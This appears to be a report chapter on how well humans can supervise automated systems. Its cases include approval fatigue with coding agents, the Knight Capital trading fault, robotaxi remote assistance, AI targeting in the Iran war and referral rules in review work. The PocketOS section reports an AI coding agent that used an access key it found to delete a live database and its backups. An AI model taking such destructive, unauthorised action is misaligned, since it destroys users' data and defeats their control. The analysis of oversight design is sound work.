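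Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that tired people accept easily, which would make careful review even harder.

The evidence supports some steps of this argument better than others. Anthropic's experiment and the survey by Salerno and colleagues both suggest that repeated prompts make people less careful. But a falling catch rate within one session is a sign of fatigue or habit, which a break might cure, and does not show that anyone lost a skill. To show skill loss, researchers would have to test programmers on the same kinds of error over months and compare them with similar programmers who used agents less. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no experiment in which it occurred.

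Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps one by one than newer users do, but they interrupt the agent more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may be shifting their attention from single commands to the work as a whole, although frequent interruptions do not prove that they interrupt at the right moments. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people still exercise judgement when they can understand what they are approving. Human review can stop serious harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that an open-source maintainer refused malicious code from an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing in July 2026.

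Mitchell and colleagues argue against assuming that people will simply adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reason that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as a plan unfolds. They accept that better tools would help but doubt that tools are enough, because explanations can mislead and tired people may not read them. They therefore propose that users sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's, work regularly without AI, and take breaks or rotate between tasks.

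They also recommend automating checks that do not require human judgement, which would remove many of the prompts that people now approve by habit. But programmers who no longer see routine commands have fewer chances to learn what normal ones look like. If an organisation automates these checks and still expects its programmers to take over after three blocked actions, it needs to give them that practice some other way.

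## Matching the speed of execution to the speed of supervision

When a coding agent asks for approval, it waits for the answer, so a slow programmer only delays the work. Many other machines keep acting while the supervisor works out whether something is wrong, and any harm grows in the meantime. Supervising these machines works only if the person is fast enough, which a designer can estimate before the system goes into use.

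### Calculating the time available

Let *r* be the harm done per second once something has gone wrong, and *H* the largest harm the organisation will accept from one incident. The time available is

*T* = *H* / *r*

The *time to stop*, *S*, runs from the start of the wrong action until a supervisor has halted it. It is the sum of the times taken to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and do it. Supervision keeps the harm within the limit only if *S* is no longer than *T*. Otherwise, the harm will be roughly *r* × *S*.

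The calculation also works for slow systems. Suppose a faulty update makes the benefits agency's system wrongly stop 200 extra payments a day, and the director will accept at most 600 wrongful stops from such a fault. The agency then has three days to stop the fault. If it learns of faults only from objections, which take two weeks to arrive and another week to trace to the update, its time to stop is 21 days. By then 4,200 people have lost their payments, seven times the director's limit, so the system is too fast for the people supervising it.

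The director has to choose *H*, because it is a judgement about what the agency can tolerate. A designer should use the worst plausible rate for *r* and a slow response time, rather than an average one, for *S*. If the average response takes exactly as long as the time available, many responses will come too late.

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. Some actions do all their damage at once, so a person can prevent the harm only before the action starts, or repair it afterwards if the action is reversible.

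### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trading

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened.

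In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function. When the market opened, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customer requests that Knight had already filled.

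The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. These combined positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and the eventual loss averaged about $170,000 a second.

| Time since the fault began | Unwanted positions at the average rate | Eventual loss at the average rate |
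|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.17 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected. At the average rate, they would have passed it in less than a second. The rate was probably lower at first, because staff later made the fault worse, but even at a tenth of the average, the account would have passed its limit in about eight seconds. Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders, so the router kept sending them.

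If Knight had been willing to lose $10 million, its staff would have had 59 seconds to stop the faulty trading. They also had a chance to prevent the loss before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". That left 89 minutes to act, about twice as long as the faulty trading lasted, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

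Once the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in the account. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, so it relied entirely on people to spot a problem. It did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate.

Staff took longer to understand the problem, because the account held positions from several sources and they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team searched for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

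The team was trying to find the missed server, which meant tracing a fault through code that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. To justify disconnecting the router, someone only had to establish that Knight did not want the positions. A rule that lets staff stop first and diagnose later does more than a better screen would to shorten the time they need to understand a problem before acting, but managers have to accept some unnecessary stops.

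Knight knew how to build automatic stops, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down by themselves when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. In October 2011, another desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it mistakenly used test data for live prices. Knight changed that system to stop quoting prices after a trade, but did not ask whether other systems needed a similar control. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for breaches of its market access rule. Knight accepted the penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

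### PocketOS: a deletion in one command

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. An AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Much of the story comes from the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account Information Age reports. He says the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where programmers test changes away from the live system, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It then deleted a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

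Railway has confirmed the main steps in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database*. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access key on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command. The key gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered keys with narrower access. Railway's system carried out the command immediately, with no way to undo it.

The post does not confirm the nine-second figure, but the exact time matters little because a single command did all the damage. Someone watching the agent would have had to stop it before it sent that command. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model produces such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a question.

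PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and fell back on a three-month-old backup, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway needed two days to recover the newer data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Some critics said that Crane had given the agent too much access, and he replied that the agent had found the key by itself. The distinction matters little in an audit of who can execute what, because a program that can read a key can do whatever the key permits, whether or not anyone intended it to.

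Railway already kept data recoverable for 48 hours when people deleted a volume through its website. The agent's command deleted a volume through a different route, which had no such delay. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes.

### How long people need to take over

Researchers have measured takeover time most often in drivers, usually in a simulator. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers resuming control from an automated car and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, partly because some situations were much more urgent than others. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who faced no emergency took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

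These times mostly record when the driver starts to act, which can be well before the driver is in full control. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35 seconds.

A person who gets a warning knows that something needs attention but still has to find out what. A driver who looks up from a phone can see the car ahead at once, but needs to watch it for a while to judge whether it is slowing down. The driver must also check the mirrors, remember what the automated system was doing and work out which responses are safe. In a study by Christian Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers given seven, but generally made poorer decisions.

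Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite a definition of meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices in adequate time. A driver who has both hands on the wheel after two seconds may not yet be able to make an informed choice. The time to stop should therefore run until the person can make a sound decision and carry it out, even though the first movement is easier to measure. In Tempe, the alert came too late for even a quick reaction.

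Operators of complicated systems may need far longer than drivers to understand what the system is doing. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn the state of the process. Driving times are therefore a poor guide to how long a trader or a database engineer needs, and an organisation has to measure how long its own staff take.

### Approving targets in the Iran war

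In the cases so far, the machine acted first and people tried to catch up. In military targeting, the machine can set the pace even when a person must approve every strike beforehand.

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can also use it to list and rank targets, and it suggests which unit should strike and with what weapons.

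A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long anyone considered a target, because several people may have worked in parallel. If 20 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners had also selected many of the targets before the war. The pace later fell. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

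We would need to know how many reviewers there were and how long a proper check takes to judge whether they had enough time. The US military does not appear to have published either figure. Concern about speed is still widespread. Some former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". These concerns are informed, but none is based on measured review times.

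### The disputed accounts of the Minab strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm in war, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children.

The official findings are incomplete. A general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, took over a Pentagon inquiry. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the general submitted an initial report in April and Central Command has held it since. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, when EconoTimes ran *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

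In September, independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The finding about the point of impact does not show whether those who chose the target knew it was a school.

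According to most accounts from unnamed officials, the information about the site was out of date. The building had once belonged to the military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. The accounts differ on how much AI contributed.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In this account, the compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades and that military lawyers reviewed. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images had little reason to suspect a mistake. Albergotti argues that software, or even an internet search, might have found the school.

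Other reports give AI a larger role. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's account of the unreleased inquiry. That account lists flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, a broader finding than the headline suggests.

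The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a Los Angeles Times investigation, which reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not exchange the information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

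Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. That may well be true, but it leaves open what that person knew and had time to check. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) say that whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target is a narrow question. A system that only speeds up planning can still contribute to such an error if it leaves reviewers less time to find out that a record is old. No published evidence yet establishes whether this happened at Minab.

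### Closing the gap, and what it costs

If supervisors cannot stop a machine in time, and supervision cannot be made faster, an organisation can slow the machine, have it stop itself at a limit, or move the human decision earlier.

Slowing the machine reduces *r*. If Knight's staff could reliably stop the router within ten minutes, and the firm would accept a loss of $10 million, the loss could grow by at most about $16,700 a second, a tenth of the actual rate. Running the router at a tenth of its speed would have limited a rare fault but delayed customers' orders on every busy day. Delaying a deletion does much less harm, because few people need data to disappear within the hour. The owner pays for two more days of storage and must wait if the data really has to go. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake within those 48 hours.

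Delaying strikes would sacrifice the military advantage of speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools help leaders to decide "faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If Feldstein is right, slower approval would lose less of that advantage than commanders assume, at least for fixed sites that will still be there the next day. It could lose much more of it when a missile launcher is about to move or fire.

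An automatic limit can stop a system without waiting for a person to react. If Knight had linked its $2 million limit to the router, and its positions had lost value in the same proportion as they eventually did, the loss at that limit would have been about $140,000. Another control could have compared the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. But someone has to choose the limit in advance, and a limit low enough to catch faults early will also stop some legitimate activity.

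False stops can still be worth their cost. If a limit wrongly halted trading 12 times a year, at $50,000 per halt, the firm would lose $600,000 a year. Preventing a single loss of $460 million would pay for more than 760 years of such halts. The case for automatic stops is weaker when stopping is itself dangerous. Uber delayed its test car's braking because it feared unnecessary hard stops, and an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air while its crew investigates. Designers also have to plan for the limit to fail, since people who rely on it may stop watching.

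Moving the human decision earlier gives people time to think before the machine starts. A second technician could have checked Knight's eight servers at any time before the market opened, and the SEC concluded that this simple check could have prevented the event. An organisation can also have a person approve a list of targets, a set of trading rules or the access an agent receives. But that person can't know everything that will be true when the machine acts, so the approval may be out of date by then. If Albergotti's sources are right, this happened at Minab, where a decision to treat a building as military remained in place after its military use had ended.

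An approval can carry an expiry date, after which the machine may not act on it until someone has checked the facts again. Software can do part of that check. Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Such software also catches only some errors, and it can miss a school for the same reason a person would if both rely on the same outdated record.

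Rechecking by hand would bring back the shortage of time. If a thorough check of one site took two hours, 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours. If each reviewer worked 12 hours a day, the military would need 167 reviewers to finish in the last 24 hours before the strikes. If it allowed 48 hours, it would need only 84, but some of the checks would be almost two days old when the missiles were launched.

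## Counting the people who keep an automated service running

Organisations can also make up for a machine's inaccuracy by hiring more people, and the service can still look automatic because customers may never see them. For example, someone in a distant office may tell a driverless car which lane is open, or someone may later watch the video from a shop without tills to work out who took what.

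Three measures show how much of the work these people do. *Interventions per unit of work* is how often a person helps, for example per 1,000 miles or per 1,000 sales. *Minutes per intervention* is how long each one takes. A car that needs ten two-minute interventions in 1,000 miles uses 20 minutes of human work over that distance. *People per machine* also includes staff who are on break, waiting for work or kept spare for busy periods, so it can be much higher than those 20 minutes suggest.

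### What remote assistants control

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. At most of them, a remote assistant gives advice and the vehicle's software decides whether to act on it. Assistants at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, cannot steer, brake or accelerate a vehicle, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

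Waymo's reply describes a similar job at its robotaxi service. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle, it sends a question to an assistant, who usually answers within seconds and then takes the next question from any car in the fleet. Assistants do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February it had used this only in training.

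Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they may take over a car that has stopped or is barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to Tesla's reply. Electrek (2026) counts three crashes in Tesla's reports to the US regulator in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, an operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The third crash was in Houston.

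Wrong advice can also cause a car to make a mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car wrong information. Waymo's software can reject an assistant's advice, but in this case it didn't. An assistant can therefore have real authority over what a car does without steering it.

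The operator in the Tempe crash had to notice danger herself, whereas Waymo's assistants wait for the car to send a request. This makes the assistants' work less tiring, but they cannot correct a mistake if the software never sends a request about it.

### Staff per vehicle

In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, wrote that people were remotely assisting its cars 2–4% of the time in complex city driving. Cruise told CNBC that a car asked for help about every four to five miles, though it often resolved the problem before anyone looked. The company had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The New York Times had just reported 1.5 workers per car, but that figure covered all operations staff.

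In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress.

| Service | Staff counted | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | All operations staff | About 0.7 |
| China's earlier rule | Remote operators | About 3 |
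| Cruise, 2023 | Remote assistants | 15–20 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | Remote assistants on duty | About 43 |
| Tesla, March 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo's ratio is based on the number of assistants on duty, not the number employed. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that requires 294 people, or about one for every ten vehicles, before allowing for holidays or sickness.

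The same figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars could have received. Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week, so even if its assistants never paused, they could have spent an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each ride. The cars drove about ten miles per ride, including miles without a passenger, so people clearly were not driving them remotely most of the time. But a few seconds of advice may decide whether a car gets past an obstacle or blocks the road, so the limit does not show how well the cars would manage alone.

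All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. Waymo says only that software improvements have reduced its requests per mile. That trend will be important because the company plans to expand from about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio of assistants to vehicles, the larger fleet would need about 467 assistants on duty at any time.

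### How many machines one person can supervise

Let *A* be the time a machine can be left alone between interventions and *I* the time each intervention takes. The largest number of machines one person can supervise is

*N* = *A* / *I* + 1

Researchers who study teams of robots call the number of robots one person can supervise *fan-out*. Suppose each self-driving car runs alone for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help from a human assistant. While one car runs alone, the assistant can help 30 others for a minute each, so one assistant can supervise 31 cars.

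This works only if no two cars need help at once. If calls come at random and vary in length around an average of one minute, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about four minutes before help begins. At any moment, four or five of the 31 cars would be waiting or receiving help. With 15 cars, the average wait falls to about 44 seconds, but the service is then paying an assistant who has nothing to do for slightly more than half the time.

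Cruise's figures fit this pattern. If each car needed help 2–4% of the time, the formula would allow 25 to 50 cars per assistant, but Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

An assistant also needs time to understand each new situation. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) modelled one person controlling several drones. Their estimate of how many drones the person could handle fell by up to 67% when they included delays from queues and from the person losing track of what was happening.

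In a large team, assistants who are free can take calls while others are busy. This helps when the calls are unrelated, but not when one event makes all the cars need help at the same time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

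In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that these requests began to rise far above their usual level at about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions with dark signals, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Traffic and other drivers caused some of these stops, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

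Such a queue can form quickly. If 700 cars request help at once and 70 assistants are free, each taking 30 seconds per answer, the last cars wait five minutes. The same team could easily handle 700 requests spread over an hour.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The rule that made the cars send these requests was also partly to blame. Waymo had introduced it as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted it to a much larger fleet. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that fewer cars need to send them.

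In its reply to Markey, Zoox, another robotaxi company, said it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. The company loses rides this way, but it keeps demand for help within what the staff can handle.

Several companies told Markey that their vehicles can reach a safe state without an assistant. That may protect the passengers, but a car waiting at a junction can still block a bus or a fire engine.

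### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers leave a shop without paying at a till. It uses video and other data to work out what each person took, then sends a receipt. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* summarises a report by the news site The Information that in mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. More than 1,000 remote employees labelled video to train the system and reviewed cases where it failed.

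Amazon denied that people were watching shoppers live. The Amazon executive Dilip Kumar told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, that people reviewed only a small share of receipts, mainly where the system had low confidence. He said that 700 in 1,000 "sounds high" but would not give the real figure. He also said that Amazon had labelled a significant portion of early transactions in its larger shops to train the software, but not while the system was producing receipts.

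The two accounts may cover different work. A total of 700 could include many training labels, while Kumar's "small portion" covers only receipt checks. Labeling is part of developing the software and should become less necessary as it improves, but receipt checks will be needed as long as the system makes mistakes. Amazon has not published separate counts for the two tasks, which would be needed to determine how much of the service people were providing.

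The number of sales checked has a large effect on labour costs. If a receipt check took as long as serving a customer at a till, checking 700 of every 1,000 sales would take 70% of the cashiers' time, while checking 50 would take 5%.

Amazon began removing Just Walk Out from its US Fresh grocery shops in April 2024 (Day, 2024, *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system*). Kumar said the reason was that people on large shopping trips want to see a running total. Amazon has since decided to close its Go and Fresh shops, but says Just Walk Out operates in over 360 locations run by other companies. The withdrawal from grocery shops is therefore weak evidence that the cost of human review made the technology unworkable.

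### Why supervision costs grow with volume

In Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), Juan Mateos-Garcia argues that supervision can limit how far an automated service expands. When data scientists improve an algorithm, the improvement applies to millions of decisions at little extra cost, but supervisors have to check decisions one at a time. Supervision therefore takes up most of the labour bill as volume grows.

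Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *r* the reward for a right decision, *p* the penalty for a wrong one and *k* the share of decisions that people check. In the model, supervision is worthwhile if

(*r* + *p*)(1 − *a*)*k* > *c*

where *c* is the average cost of supervision per decision, including decisions nobody checks. The left side is the gain from turning errors into right decisions. The model assumes that supervisors correct every error they check, so it overstates the gain from real ones.

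For example, suppose a company earns €1 per decision, pays €6 for each human review and spends €1 million a year on its software.

| Decisions a year | Share reviewed | Income | Cost of review | Profit after software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10% | €5 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| 10 million | 10% | €10 million | €6 million | €3 million |
| 10 million | 20% | €10 million | €12 million | −€3 million |

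The company can double in size and make more money if it still has to review only one decision in ten, but it loses money if harder cases raise that share to one in five. Mateos-Garcia expects accuracy to fall eventually, because a larger service gets stranger cases and gives people more reason to game it. This is an assumption, and Waymo reports that its requests per mile are falling as its fleet grows.

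Robotaxis may also save labour overall even if they need many support staff. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, describes a 2024 model in which robotaxis cut frontline taxi jobs by 57–76%. Labour remained a significant expense, but the service's ability to compete depended more on how heavily the company used each vehicle. These projections depend on how many vehicles each worker can support.

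The benefits agency has a harder problem, because it wants a person to check every proposal. That takes 200 hours of review a day, which requires 29 reviewers instead of five. If each reviewer works 220 of the year's 250 working days, the agency has to employ 33 to have 29 there each day. If it extends the system to another benefit and the number of proposals doubles, the software will cost little more to run, but the agency will need 58 reviewers at work each day. With only the present five, reviewers would have about one minute per case and would catch fewer errors.

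As a system becomes more accurate, each error prevented by review costs more. If an hour of review costs €40, checking all 1,000 proposals costs €8,000 a day. If there are 50 wrongful stops to find, preventing each one costs at least €160. If an improved system makes only 20, the cost rises to at least €400 each. The director may still think this worth paying so that someone can pay their rent, but the agency has to budget for it before it expands the system.

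### When the labour misleads people

Human help is a reasonable part of development if the system learns from it, the need for it falls over time, and the people relying on the service know about it. Labelling the first shopping trips in a new kind of shop can meet these conditions. A company may also decide to keep the help permanently, as long as it includes the staff in its costs and has enough of them for days when the system needs more help than usual.

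A supplier misleads buyers if it presents the combined accuracy of its software and staff as the accuracy of the software alone. For example, a supplier's employees might quietly correct the errors of the benefits agency's system during a trial. If the supplier later withdraws those employees, the agency will see more wrongful stops even though the software hasn't changed. Before signing a contract, the agency should ask for all three measures of human work and test the system without the employees' help.

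Regulators need to know what happens when many machines require help at once. They could not have seen the risk of queues in San Francisco from an average ratio of 43 cars to one assistant. After the blackout, Cummings called for regulation of how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

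The public also has an interest in who these workers are and what they can see. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and the assistants' tasks include checking whether a car is occupied or clean. Markey has accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" and urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

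Waymo told Markey that its intervention rates are trade secrets. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, objected that companies do not measure them in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the figures from a regulator that can keep them confidential, but the objection about comparisons is stronger. A car that requests confirmation whenever it is uncertain will have a higher intervention rate than one that proceeds without it, and may well be safer. If regulators published only that rate, companies could lower it by making their cars request confirmation less often. Regulators should therefore define an intervention the same way for every company, and publish the rate alongside figures for crashes, long stops and the time cars spend waiting for an answer.

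## Designing the review and the power to stop

Supervisors also need the right cases to review, useful evidence and the power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues divide supervision into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or halt individual outputs before they cause harm, as a radiologist does when correcting an AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, people study results across many cases, then change the system or the way staff use it. In the compliance layer, someone enforces laws and contracts, such as a hospital officer who can order the retraining of a model. Problems can move between layers, as when a reviewer who keeps finding the same mistake asks the developers to fix its cause.

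### Choosing which cases reach a person

A *referral rule* determines which cases the machine passes to a person. In the classic version, the reject rule, which C. K. Chow set out in 1970, the machine gives no answer whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) explains that, for a reviewer who never errs, this threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. At the benefits agency, a 12-minute review costs €8. If the director would pay €400 to prevent a wrongful stop, a review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 2%. If reviewers can't handle all the cases above that threshold, they should take those with the largest expected saving.

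Reviewers make mistakes, so referral improves accuracy only if they are right more often than the machine on the cases they receive. In the paper's environmental case study, reviewers had to be right about 93% of the time to break even, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the results worse.

Suppose the agency's system gives each proposal a confidence score, and the five reviewers check only the 175 with the lowest scores, which contain 30 of the 50 errors. With 12 minutes for each proposal, they catch 80% of the wrong stops they see and cancel 2% of the justified ones. The table compares this with two ways of reviewing everything. As before, a wrong stop counts five times as much as the cancellation of a justified one.

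| | Wrong stops left | Justified stops cancelled | Total errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers rush all 1,000 cases | 30 | 19 | 49 | 169 |
| Five reviewers take the 175 least certain | 26 | 3 | 29 | 133 |
| 29 reviewers check all 1,000 properly | 10 | 19 | 29 | 69 |

Referral removes 20 errors a day without extra staff, mostly because reviewers no longer cancel justified stops at a glance. Of the 26 wrongful stops left, reviewers missed six and nobody looked at the other 20. Checking the 825 cases that nobody reviews would cost €6,600 a day and prevent 16 more wrongful stops, at a little over €400 each.

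The benefit depends on how well the system's certainty predicts its errors. If the 175 cases contained only 20 of the 50 errors, the weighted cost would be about 173, slightly higher than if reviewers rushed through every case.

The machine's uncertainty about a case also doesn't mean that a person would do better. Suppose the system decides 70% of self-employed claimants' cases correctly and reviewers decide 65% correctly. For claimants with two employers, the system gets 90% right and reviewers get 98%. A rule that refers uncertain cases to reviewers would send them the self-employed claimants, where they add errors, and leave the system the two-employer cases, where reviewers would help.

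*Learning to defer* trains the referral rule on the person's errors as well as the machine's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) do this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* by adding "defer" to the answers a model can give and changing how training penalises its mistakes. The model can then learn to keep a difficult case if the expert would probably get it wrong too.

This requires a record of the reviewers' decisions on cases with known answers, which few organisations have. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes choosing the examples that reveal most about where an expert goes wrong, so that fewer are needed. The record may also go out of date when staff change or gain experience.

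*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a system that keeps learning while its reviewers are busy. Referring a case is more burdensome when the queue is long, but the system gets feedback only on the cases it refers. If it makes a mistake with high confidence, the case never reaches a person and the system gets no feedback on the error. The agency can find some of these errors by having someone check a random sample of the system's high-confidence stops.

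### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a referral rule on almost 106,000 women who attended breast screening in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

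Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly cleared.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
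|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

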